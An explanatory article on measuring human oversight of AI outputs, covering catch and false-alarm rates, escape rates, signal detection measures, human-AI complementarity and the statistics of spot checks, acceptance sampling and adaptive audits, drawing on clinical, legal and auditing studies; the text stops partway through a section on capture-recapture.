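# Measuring human performance in AI-assisted work, and spot checks for hidden defects in AI outputs

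## What is measured: errors caught, false alarms and errors that escape

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when the risks call for it. The paper judges effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and hospitals and courts rely on it as a last safeguard. An organisation can usually identify who approved an output, but few know how often that person would have noticed an error in it. Researchers can measure this by giving the person outputs with known faults, and an organisation can inspect a random sample of finished work to estimate how many faults got through.

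### A clinician approves a message

Many clinics let patients write to them through a secure web portal, and some now use a language model to draft the reply. The clinician sees the question and the draft, then sends the draft, edits it or writes a new reply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 16-week study of 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting, reproduces one exchange. A patient recovering from norovirus had a stool sample to send in. According to the draft, the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks, and the patient should wait until then. The clinician saw that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation, advised waiting four weeks, and added what could follow if the value came back high. Somebody skimming the draft would have had no reason to question it, because nothing in it looks wrong.

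Suppose a clinician reviews a thousand AI-drafted replies to patients. The number of wrong or incomplete replies that patients receive depends on the drafting model as well as on how well the clinician checks. A careless clinician may let few bad replies through because a very good model produces few, while a clinician who catches most of a weak model's errors can still miss dozens.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used another AI model to label errors in the AI drafts for 1,570 patient messages from Stanford Health Care. The better of two versions of this labeller flagged at least one error in 307 drafts, about 20%. Clinicians had not yet edited these drafts, so the figure doesn't show whether they noticed the errors or what patients read. The labels were also unreliable. When checked against one physician's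 reading of 100 of the messages, that version found 59 of 102 errors, and 75 of its 134 labels were false.

The vocabulary for taking such cases apart is small, and the terms keep the same meaning throughout.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Overseer | A person whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions and correct or stop the bad ones |
| Defect | An error in an AI output that matters for its use, whether something wrong or something missing |
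| Hidden defect | A defect that ordinary reading does not reveal and that nobody has reported |
| Ground truth | The known correct answer against which one scores an overseer or a check |
| Prevalence | The share of outputs that are defective before anyone checks them |
| Catch rate | The share of defective outputs that a checker identifies as defective |
| False alarm rate | The share of sound outputs that a checker wrongly rejects |
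| Escape rate | The share of all outputs that are defective and get past every check |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking |
| Planted defect | A defect that a tester puts in deliberately, to see whether a checker finds it |
| Spot check | Close inspection of a randomly chosen sample of outputs |
| Targeted check | Inspection of outputs that somebody chose because they looked risky |
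| AI checker | An AI model that inspects the outputs or actions of an AI system |

The number of defects counted depends heavily on how reviewers apply the words "that matters for its use" in the definition of a defect. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *One note in three*. They ran recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which turn medical consultations into clinical notes. They then collected candidate errors in the notes and had AI models decide which ones were real. For 1,295 of the candidates, they changed only the instruction and kept the reviewing model, the evidence and every setting fixed. The model confirmed 9.3% of these candidates under a strict instruction to refute a candidate wherever a defensible ground existed, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction.

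Catch rates also depend on what counts as an error. An overseer who catches serious errors but lets trivial ones pass will look diligent if only serious errors count and careless if all errors do. Reports should therefore state what counted as an error alongside each catch rate.

The results also depend on the unit counted. Fox and colleagues confirmed 618 errors in their full set. Grouping errors that a single correction would fix reduced the count to about 265, while grouping by similar wording reduced it to between 352 and 529. Counting defective outputs instead of errors avoids this problem, but a draft with three defects then counts only once. A clinician who repairs one of them and misses the other two has recognised that the draft was defective but still sent it with two defects.

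### Wrong content and missing content

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates two kinds of error in AI-assisted legal drafting. Errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, a misquoted source or a misstated holding, appear in the draft, so a lawyer can look them up. Errors of omission are things the draft leaves out, such as a controlling precedent, and Williams concludes that the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was meant to do.

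Medical notes supply examples of both. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up a physical examination for consultations held by telephone. In one consultation, the clinician says aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note describes the rash anyway. A clinician who remembers the call and reads that section has the information needed to delete it. If the note omits an allergy that the patient mentioned, there is no text to prompt the same clinician to correct it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, also says that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

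Williams puts the point too strongly for some settings. The clinician in the norovirus exchange did find an omission, because they knew something about the patient that the draft lacked. Williams's point applies to overseers who have only the output, but those who were in the room or know the file can check the output against what they know.

Omissions are also easy to overcount. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found one invention and six omissions. The invention was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. To assess the omissions, the investigators checked notes that the same physicians had written by hand on the same cases. In 21 of 36 notes, the physician had left out the same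 item, and the investigators took this to suggest that the items mattered little. That is plausible, but a blind spot shared by the physicians could produce the same result. The catch rate of five in six for inventions is also weakly supported, because it comes from a single invented item.

Wrong and missing content need separate catch rates. If an overseer catches 90% of outputs with wrong content and 30% of those with something missing, the overall catch rate is 60% when the two kinds are equally common. When omissions make up 80% of the defects, it falls to 42%, even though the overseer is working in the same way. The mix is uncertain in practice. Fox and colleagues found published scribe audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, compared with 23.1% in their own, and they argue that differences in how the auditors counted could produce a gap of that size.

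### Why an approval is weak evidence

AI scribes come with the reassurance that a clinician signs every note. Similarly, under a model rule that judges in New York's courts may adopt, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must review it carefully, and their signature certifies that they did. Williams regards this as a category error, in which institutions that lack evidence about how often a tool fails, and how often anyone notices, rely on procedure instead. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, explicitly states the assumption underlying its workflow, that expert reviewers will detect every critical error before the letter goes out.

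Edit records are a little more informative than signatures. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. An unchanged note could mean that the physician read it carefully and found nothing to fix, or that the physician never opened it. The physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, which could reflect differences in diligence, specialty or how much they dislike the AI's writing style.

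Adoption figures indicate a good deal about how useful AI drafts are, but they don't measure errors either. The Dutch-speaking clinicians chose to start from the AI draft in 58% of 919 messages, and fewer than half of those replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and lists edit distance (how much the clinician changed) and message length as common measures. An edit count doesn't show which drafts were defective, and someone has to establish that before anyone can tell whether the edits were made in the right places.

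A little arithmetic shows how empty a low override rate can be. The share of outputs that an overseer rejects is

override rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

A dashboard could show the same 5% override rate in three different situations. In the first, 5% of the outputs are defective and the overseer catches every one without any false alarms. In the second, 20% are defective and the overseer catches a quarter of them. In the third, 20% are defective and the overseer rejects one output in twenty at random, without reading any.

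Automation bias is a well-documented reason to fear the bad explanations. It is the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation and disregarding information that contradicts it, and researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong; inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experimenters had simulated the system and made its advice wrong far more often than a good product's would be, so the size of the fall does not carry over to a clinic. The review also notes a plausible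 worry, which none of its studies had tested directly, that a language model's fluent prose makes the bias worse.

Regulators can assess human oversight of AI with checklists or with empirical tests of the people doing it. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe checklists as simple but potentially ineffective, and empirical tests as expensive to run in the many settings where people oversee AI.

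### From the catch rate to the escape rate

Every reviewed output ends in one of four ways. The overseer rejects a defective output (a catch), accepts a defective one (a miss), rejects a sound one (a false alarm) or accepts a sound one. The catch rate and the false alarm rate summarise all four, because any defective output that isn't caught is a miss and any sound output that isn't rejected is a correct acceptance. Williams draws nearly the same pair of rates from research on "appropriate reliance", which means using a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Those rates are how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

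These rates describe the overseer. To describe the delivered work one needs to know how bad the outputs were to begin with:

escape rate = prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

If 18% of outputs are defective and the overseer catches 90% of them, 1.8% of all outputs are defective and get through. If 2% are defective and the overseer catches 10% of them, this escape rate is also 1.8%. A spot check of the finished work could not distinguish the two operations. But if the AI system suddenly got worse and 18% of outputs were defective in both, the escape rate would stay at 1.8% with the first overseer and rise to 16.2% with the second.

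The formula assumes that the overseer repairs every defect they catch. Gaube and colleagues separate monitoring from intervention because this doesn't always happen. An overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention has to be available at that moment. If they spot a defect but lack the authority to stop it, the defect escapes, however high the catch rate.

With two checks in a row, the formula becomes prevalence × (1 − first catch rate) × (1 − second catch rate), where the second catch rate is the rate among defects that the first check missed. Two checkers who each catch 80% of defects would together miss 4% if their misses were unrelated, and 20% if they always missed the same ones. Most real pairs presumably fall in between, and finding out where requires scoring both checkers on the same outputs.

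Statistics of this kind can apply to generated documents when the documents are sampled at random. If a firm files 1,000 AI-assisted briefs and someone examines 100 at random, the share of defective briefs among the 100 estimates the share among the 1,000, even though each brief is different. Williams doubts that such statistics apply to generated documents at all. Software that sorts the documents in a lawsuit works on a fixed set, so one can compute the share of relevant documents it found. Williams argues that a generated brief, by contrast, is a particular piece of writing, and a verdict on it does not generalise. This is true of a single brief, but it does not rule out estimates from a random sample of many.

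### Sensitivity and criterion

Catch rate alone is a poor measure because an overseer can catch every error by rejecting every output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, addresses this by splitting performance into two parts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to overseers who must find inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task.

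Picture every output as giving the overseer some degree of suspicion. Defective outputs arouse more of it on average, but the amounts vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The overseer rejects any output whose suspicion passes a certain line. How far apart the curves lie is the overseer's sensitivity, written d′. Where the line falls is the criterion, c. Both follow from the two rates:

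d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the overseer rejects sound and defective outputs at the same rate. A positive c means that the overseer is reluctant to reject outputs, and a negative c means that the overseer is inclined to reject them.

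Suppose one overseer, Ana, catches 84% of defective outputs and wrongly rejects 16% of sound ones, while another, Ben, catches 98% and wrongly rejects half. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they tell defective outputs from sound ones about equally well, but Ben rejects outputs on much weaker suspicion. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are defective, Ana lets 16 of them through and rejects 144 sound ones, while Ben lets 2 through and rejects 450. Which overseer an organisation should prefer depends on how serious each kind of error is, which d′ does not measure.

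In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain why recording only detections can mislead researchers who study the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance as people keep watch for rare events. Studies have mostly measured the decrement by falling detection rates and interpreted the fall as a loss of sensitivity. But a stricter criterion for reporting a target also lowers the detection rate. Researchers need false alarms to tell the two apart, because false alarms rise when sensitivity is lost and fall when the criterion becomes stricter. Even recording false alarms doesn't help if they start near zero, as they often do when targets are rare, because they have no room to fall.

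Instructions and rewards can shift a criterion, but a loss of sensitivity more likely calls for better information, a clearer display or more training.

A test of overseers therefore has to include enough sound outputs as well as enough defective ones. If someone catches all 20 defective outputs, or never rejects a sound one, z becomes infinite and d′ can't be calculated. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of visual perception, used the usual correction, which is to add half a count to the cell that is zero. With so few cases, the estimate is imprecise whichever correction is used.

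The theory fits oversight imperfectly. These formulas assume that the two curves have the same shape and width, and that each output gets a single yes-or-no verdict. A single verdict suits long documents poorly. Omissions are a problem for the whole model, because if a missing fact leaves no trace in the text, the output arouses as much suspicion as a sound one, the curves coincide, and moving the line only adds false alarms. The method works well enough for narrower tasks. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, for instance, used it in two online experiments to score people who confirmed or rejected information that an AI system had extracted.

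### Person alone, AI alone, and the two together

The mammogram figures above compare how the same readers performed with right advice and with wrong advice. Part of the gap may come from right advice improving their performance, and part from wrong advice worsening it. Separating the two effects requires knowing how the readers perform without advice. More generally, any claim that oversight helps needs scores for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

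When an overseer approves or rejects AI outputs, "AI alone" means what would happen if every output went out unchecked. Studies use "person alone" to mean either a person doing the whole job without AI, like the physicians who wrote discharge notes by hand, or a person judging the AI's outputs without help from any other tool.

Researchers use the term complementarity when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and rank it as the most ambitious goal on their scale. Handover requires only that a person take over when the system fails. Error detection requires the overseer to identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy also requires the overseer to leave good outputs alone.

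Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, turned the idea into quantities one can count. A model and a human (in their case a committee of raters) answer the same questions, and each answer is right or wrong. Write A = 1 when the model is right and H = 1 when the human is. Then

opportunity = Pr(H = 1 and A = 0)

risk = Pr(H = 0 and A = 1)

The opportunity is the share of questions that the model gets wrong and the human gets right, and the risk is the share where the reverse is true. If a rule chooses whose answer to use on each question, the combined accuracy is the model's accuracy, plus the part of the opportunity where the rule chooses the human's answer, minus the part of the risk where it does the same.

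A perfect rule, which Shi and colleagues call an oracle, would pick a right answer whenever either party had one. Its accuracy would be the model's accuracy plus the whole opportunity. Counting from the human's side, it is equally the human's accuracy plus the whole risk. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of the two shares:

greatest possible gain = min(opportunity, risk)

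A human and a model of equal accuracy may help each other a great deal or not at all, depending on whether they fail on the same questions. Shi and colleagues track this with the excess joint error, Pr(both wrong) − Pr(human wrong) × Pr(model wrong), which is zero when the errors are unrelated and grows as the human's and the model's mistakes overlap more.

They also split human accuracy by whether the model answered the question correctly. In a review job, accuracy where the AI was wrong is the catch rate, and accuracy where it was right is one minus the false alarm rate.

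### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are defective. Working unassisted, a reviewer rejects 40 of the defective outputs and 180 of the 900 sound ones. With an assistant that shows a short argument for each output, the reviewer rejects 20 defective outputs and 108 sound ones. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern in real raters, who corrected fewer of the AI's errors with assistance even where their overall accuracy rose.

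| | Unassisted | Assisted | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.0% | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Escape rate | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.59 | 0.33 | undefined |
| Criterion c | 0.55 | 1.01 | undefined |
| Opportunity | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Risk | 18.0% | 10.8% | 0% |

Accuracy here is the share of outputs that the reviewer judges correctly, so unassisted it is (40 + 720) / 1,000, or 76%. With the assistant, accuracy rises by 5.2 points, even though the catch rate halves and 20 more defective outputs escape. It rises because the reviewer now accepts 72 sound outputs that they used to reject, and sound outputs outnumber defective ones nine to one. A manager who looked only at accuracy would buy the assistant without seeing that more defects escape.

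The signal detection figures help explain why the assisted reviewer caught fewer defects. The criterion rose from 0.55 to 1.01, which means the reviewer became more reluctant to reject outputs. With the old sensitivity and the new false alarm rate of 12%, the reviewer would have caught about 28 defective outputs, but the assisted reviewer caught only 20. Roughly 12 of the 20 lost catches therefore come from greater reluctance, and the other 8 from a poorer ability to tell good outputs from defective ones. Telling the reviewer to be stricter might recover the 12 lost to reluctance.

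Opportunity and risk give the same accuracies if a right verdict counts as a right human answer. The AI alone is right on 90% of outputs. Giving an unassisted reviewer the final say on every output brings an opportunity of 4 points and a risk of 18, so accuracy is 90 + 4 − 18 = 76%. With an assisted reviewer, it is 90 + 2 − 10.8 = 81.2%. An oracle that knew when to follow the reviewer would reach 94% without assistance but only 92% with it, so the assistant also lowers the highest accuracy that any way of combining the AI's and reviewer's judgments could achieve. Excess joint error rises from 0.036 to 0.061 with assistance.

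### When accuracy is the wrong target

In the last column of the table, accepting everything without review scores 90%, which is higher than either kind of review. This problem gets worse as AI systems improve. Suppose that only 1% of outputs are defective, and a first-rate overseer catches 90% of the defective ones while wrongly rejecting 2% of the sound ones. The overseer cuts the escape rate from 1% to 0.1%, but their accuracy is 97.9%, compared with 99% for accepting everything.

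Accuracy gives this answer because it prices a missed defect and a false alarm the same. In most oversight jobs they cost very different amounts. Rejecting a sound draft reply costs a clinician a few minutes of writing. Sending a reply with the wrong dose could put someone in hospital. If a missed defect costs k times as much as a false alarm, then review is better than accepting everything when

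k × prevalence × catch rate > (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

leaving aside the reviewer's wages. In the worked example, unassisted review beats no review once k exceeds 4.5. Assisted review needs k above 5.4, and by then unassisted review is already cheaper, having overtaken it at 3.6. There is no value of k at which the assisted reviewer, with the higher accuracy of the two, is the cheapest option. If a missed defect is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the bill in false-alarm units is 780 for unassisted review, 908 for assisted review and 1,000 for none.

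Accuracy is a reasonable target where the two errors do about equal harm, as when someone sorts routine enquiries between two departments. False alarms should always carry some weight, since each one delays good work. But k is rarely a single number, because some defects are more serious than others. The list of errors that Chen and colleagues used for patient messages has 59 entries, including a lack of empathy, a message that is too short and a misreading of the patient's clinical question. An overseer who catches every curt reply but misses the misread questions could still have a good catch rate, so tests need to grade defects by severity and measure a separate catch rate for the serious ones.

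## The statistics of spot checks

An organisation can estimate the escape rate by spot-checking finished work, even if it knows neither the AI system's defect rate nor the overseer's catch rate. The estimate's precision depends on the sample size, how common the defects are and how many of them the spot checker recognises.

### The chance of finding a defect

Suppose an organisation sends out 10,000 AI-drafted outputs a week, and 0.5% of them, or 50, are still defective after the overseer has finished. A spot checker who reads a defective output closely recognises it as defective 60% of the time. Let p be the prevalence among the sampled outputs and s the checker's catch rate. One random check turns up a defect only if the output is defective and the checker notices, which has probability ps, here 0.3%. The chance that n checks all turn up nothing is (1 − ps)ⁿ, so

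chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

A checker who reads 200 outputs finds 0.6 of the 50 defects on average, and finds at least one with a probability of about 45%. In more than half of all weeks the checker will report no defects at all. To get a chosen probability C of at least one find, solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ps)

For 95%, the formula gives 998 checks, or 598 if the checker never misses. It treats the draws as independent, so the same output could be drawn twice. Checking each output at most once in the week lowers the figures slightly, to about 970 and 580.

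The weekly volume doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 checks would work just as well for a stream of ten million outputs. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this to audit companies that sell access to AI models and might secretly run a cheaper model than the one advertised. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test exposes a cheat only 1% of the time, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of exposure, even though the service may handle billions of requests a day. This figure depends on their assumption that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because fraud on a smaller scale wouldn't be profitable. If the provider cheated on only 1%, the auditor would need to check 30,000 requests. Ordinary defects have no such minimum rate, and an organisation with a decent AI system should expect them to be rare.

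High failure rates, by contrast, take few checks to detect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits to test whether staff understand AI-written research. Seventeen such audits would detect a 25% failure rate with 99% probability.

Checking 1,000 outputs removes about 3 of the 50 defects and lowers the escape rate from 0.50% to 0.47%, so spot checks do little to clean up the work. They are useful for estimating the escape rate, so that the organisation can decide whether to change the AI system, retrain the overseer or check everything.

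### What a clean sample proves

When a perfect checker finds no defects in a sample of n outputs, the rule of three gives about 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the defect rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. For a checker with catch rate s, the limit is 3/(ns).

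In the example, 200 clean checks by a perfect checker would put the defect rate below 1.5%. With a checker who catches 60% of defects, the limit rises to 2.5%, so finding nothing in 200 checks is compatible with as many as 250 defective outputs a week, five times the true number.

For a clean result to limit the defect rate, the catch rate s must also be above zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chat agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, so the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule, so s was about zero for most of what the reviewers were looking for, and the clean result set no limit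 on how common those defects were.

When the checker finds a defect, a confidence interval replaces the rule of three. Suppose 1,000 checks turn up 3 defects. The standard exact method includes every rate of detected defects that gives at least a 2.5% chance of finding 3 or fewer and at least a 2.5% chance of finding 3 or more. That range is 0.06% to 0.87%, and dividing by the 60% catch rate gives an actual defect rate of 0.10% to 1.46%. Even after 1,000 careful readings, the organisation can only narrow the number of defective outputs that went out that week to between about 10 and 146.

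A programme that re-inspects 200 outputs every week can pool its results over a year, giving 10,400 checks and about 31 finds. The interval for the escape rate then narrows to between 0.34% and 0.71%, provided the rate has stayed the same. Detecting a change is harder. The organisation would need nearly 8,000 checks before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that the escape rate had doubled from 0.5% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level.

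### Correcting for a checker who makes mistakes

Spot checkers also raise false alarms. Let f be the false alarm rate, and suppose it is only 1%. Among 1,000 checked outputs, 995 are sound and produce about 10 false alarms, while the 5 defective ones produce 3 real finds. Fewer than a quarter of the flags are real. The general formula, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests, is

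share of flags that are real = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

and here it comes to 23%. A manager who took the flag rate of 1.3% for the defect rate would overstate the problem by a factor of 2.6.

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the flag rate as ps + (1 − p)f and solving for p:

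p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

With a flag rate of 1.295%, the formula returns (1.295 − 1) / (60 − 1), or 0.5%. The numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers, so a small error in the false alarm rate can greatly change the result. If the true false alarm rate were 1.3% and the organisation believed it was 1%, the formula would return 1.0%, twice the true prevalence. An error in the catch rate has much less effect. Even when the organisation knows both rates exactly, about one in six samples of 1,000 will contain fewer than 10 flags, which makes the corrected prevalence negative.

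Edwards and colleagues' example has this weakness. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowers this to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false alarm rate, because the validation study measured it on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

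Researchers now use the same correction when an AI model grades other models' outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and f from a calibration set, a group of outputs that people have also labelled, and includes the uncertainty in both rates in the confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. It can also fail when the calibration set is small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that recommend titles missing from the catalogue, one of the error rates for one dataset was based on only three human labels, and three of that dataset's four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. This avoids an impossible number, but the data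 are still too weak to support an estimate.

It is usually better to have a second person examine every flag. In the example, 1,000 checks produce only about 13 flags, so this takes little time. If the second reading is reliable, it removes the false alarms and leaves only the division by s. The catch rate takes more work to measure, because the defects the checker missed are scattered among the 987 unflagged outputs. An organisation can measure it by planting defects or by having someone else re-read some of those outputs.

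### Choosing where to look

Checkers prefer to look where they expect defects. Suppose that 1,000 of the week's 10,000 outputs belong to a category known to be risky, such as messages about medication, and that this category contains 30 of the week's 50 defects. The other 9,000 outputs contain the remaining 20. The table shows four ways to allocate 200 checks. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated number of defects in the week, assuming a known catch rate of 60%.

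| Checks on risky outputs / on the rest | Average finds | Chance of at least one find | Standard error of the weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random across all outputs | 0.6 | 45% | 64 |
| 200 / 0 | 3.6 | 97% | no estimate possible |
| 150 / 50 | 2.8 | 94% | 79 |
| 60 / 140 | 1.3 | 72% | 54 |

Putting every check on the risky outputs finds the most defects but gives no information about the other 9,000 outputs. Stratified sampling, which samples each category separately, allows an estimate for the whole stream as long as every category gets some checks. The estimate is most precise when only 60 of the 200 checks go to the risky outputs. Raising that number to 150 finds twice as many defects but makes the estimate less precise than plain random sampling would.

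Under the 150/50 split, the checker picks each risky output with probability 15% and each low-risk output with probability 0.56%, so the estimate has to weight the defects found. A defect found in the risky group stands for 6.7 outputs, and one found in the low-risk group stands for 180. Adding up these weights and dividing by the catch rate gives the correct average of 50, but this unbiased estimate can still be a poor guide to any particular week. In about 14 weeks out of 15, the checker finds nothing in the low-risk group and the estimate averages 30. In the other week, a single find in that group adds 300.

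Skipping the weights is worse. The raw find rate under the same split, corrected for the catch rate, suggests that 2.3% of outputs are defective, more than four times the truth, and further checks in the same proportions would only make the organisation more confident of it. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove this for a common arrangement in which an AI model scores every output and people audit the ones whose scores look doubtful. The plain average of the audited outputs can stay wrong however many audits people carry out. Their estimator uses the AI score F for every output, a human verdict Y where there was an audit, and the probability π with which that output was chosen:

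estimate = average of [F + (A/π)(Y − F)]

Here A is 1 for an audited output and 0 for the rest. The AI scores provide a first guess, and the audits correct it. Each correction is weighted by 1/π, where π is the output's chance of being selected for audit. This works only if the system logs π before anyone sees the human verdict and then selects outputs at random with that probability. It doesn't work if a supervisor audits whichever outputs they happen to notice, because the chance of selecting each one is then unknown.

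The probability of auditing an output must also stay above a minimum for every type of output. If nobody audits some type, the AI scores for it could be wrong by any amount, and no weighting can correct them. Ao and colleagues compare this minimum to the routine reviews that service teams already carry out on apparently easy cases. It can't be too low, because one correction can count for 20 outputs at a minimum of 5% and for 100 at 1%, which makes confidence intervals wide.

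*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows that checking only flagged items can hide what a labeller misses. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Almost all the postings it flagged as remote were remote, so the usual check of reading a sample of flagged postings would have made the model look excellent, even though it missed 55% of the remote jobs. Farahat's remedy is to sample both flagged and unflagged postings in every segment and to hide the salary from the readers, because salary was the outcome being studied. Most of the uncertainty came from the largest unflagged segment, because one reading there could represent 300 postings.

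### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Manufacturers have long used samples to decide whether to accept a delivery, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes tables for this. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) also covers records and administrative procedures, so a week of AI outputs could in principle count as a batch. The inspector draws n items and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are defective. These sampling plans start from an acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defective items that the buyer will tolerate.

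The best way to judge a plan is by how often it accepts batches of different quality. If the organisation in the example accepts a week whenever 200 checks find no defects, it accepts 89% of weeks in which 0.1% of outputs are defective, 55% of weeks at 0.5% and 9% of weeks at 2%. With a perfect checker, these figures would be 82%, 37% and 2%. The plan separates very good weeks from very bad ones, but its decisions on weeks in between are close to chance.

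Acceptance sampling can reduce the number of defects delivered if a failed batch triggers a full inspection. If the organisation holds back each week's outputs until the sample is done, and the same checker, who catches 60% of defects, reads everything in any week that fails, the average escape rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.36%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the full inspections, and the scheme requires about 4,600 checks a week.

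ISO's plans rely heavily on switching rules, which tighten inspection when quality deteriorates and relax it after a run of good batches. The 2026 edition adds a procedure for skipping inspection of randomly chosen batches from producers who qualify. ISO intends the scheme for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. An AI provider that updates its model has arguably changed the process, and the record that earned lighter inspection comes from the old model.

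### Following suspicions and stopping early

Real audits rarely follow a fixed plan. An auditor might look at ten cases, notice a pattern, look for more of the same and stop when they feel sure. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid for audits done this way. An auditor who recalculates the p-value after every case and keeps checking long enough will eventually get a significant result, even from a perfectly good system.

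Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace the p-value with a running bet. Suppose an auditor tests the claim that an AI system is right at least 90% of the time on every sizeable group of inputs, and bets that it is right only 70% of the time on the groups they choose. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each defective output multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.10, or 3, and each sound one multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If the claim is true, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whichever cases the auditor picks and whenever they stop. Six defective outputs among twenty bring the stake to about 21.6, which is enough to reject the claim.

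A pass requires another test, because an auditor who finds no problem may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues test the assumption that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of cases. They prove that no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting this assumption until the auditor has used up the budget. Even then, a pass applies only to that auditor's strategy, unless the strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists.

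Zhou and colleagues tried the method on an AI system that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. With a passing threshold of 83%, a check of the average would have passed the system. An automated auditor that started without knowing which categories were weak learned to concentrate on them. In simulations with a deliberately damaged model, an auditor who already knew where the fault lay needed only 15 to 25 cases to detect it. Auditors with weaker, fixed plans often passed the damaged model. Zhou and colleagues note that these passes are mathematically correct but easy to mistake for evidence that the system is robust.

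The method tests whether a bad group exists but doesn't estimate the escape rate. In these experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of inputs to count, which is 500 outputs in the 10,000-output example. If all 50 defects fell in one group of 500, the system would be right only 90% of the time there, and an audit with a 95% accuracy threshold could catch it. If the defects were spread evenly, there would be no bad group to find.

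### Two checkers and the defects neither found

Every formula so far needs the checker's catch rate. Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals, estimates it from the overlap between two independent checkers. If the first finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

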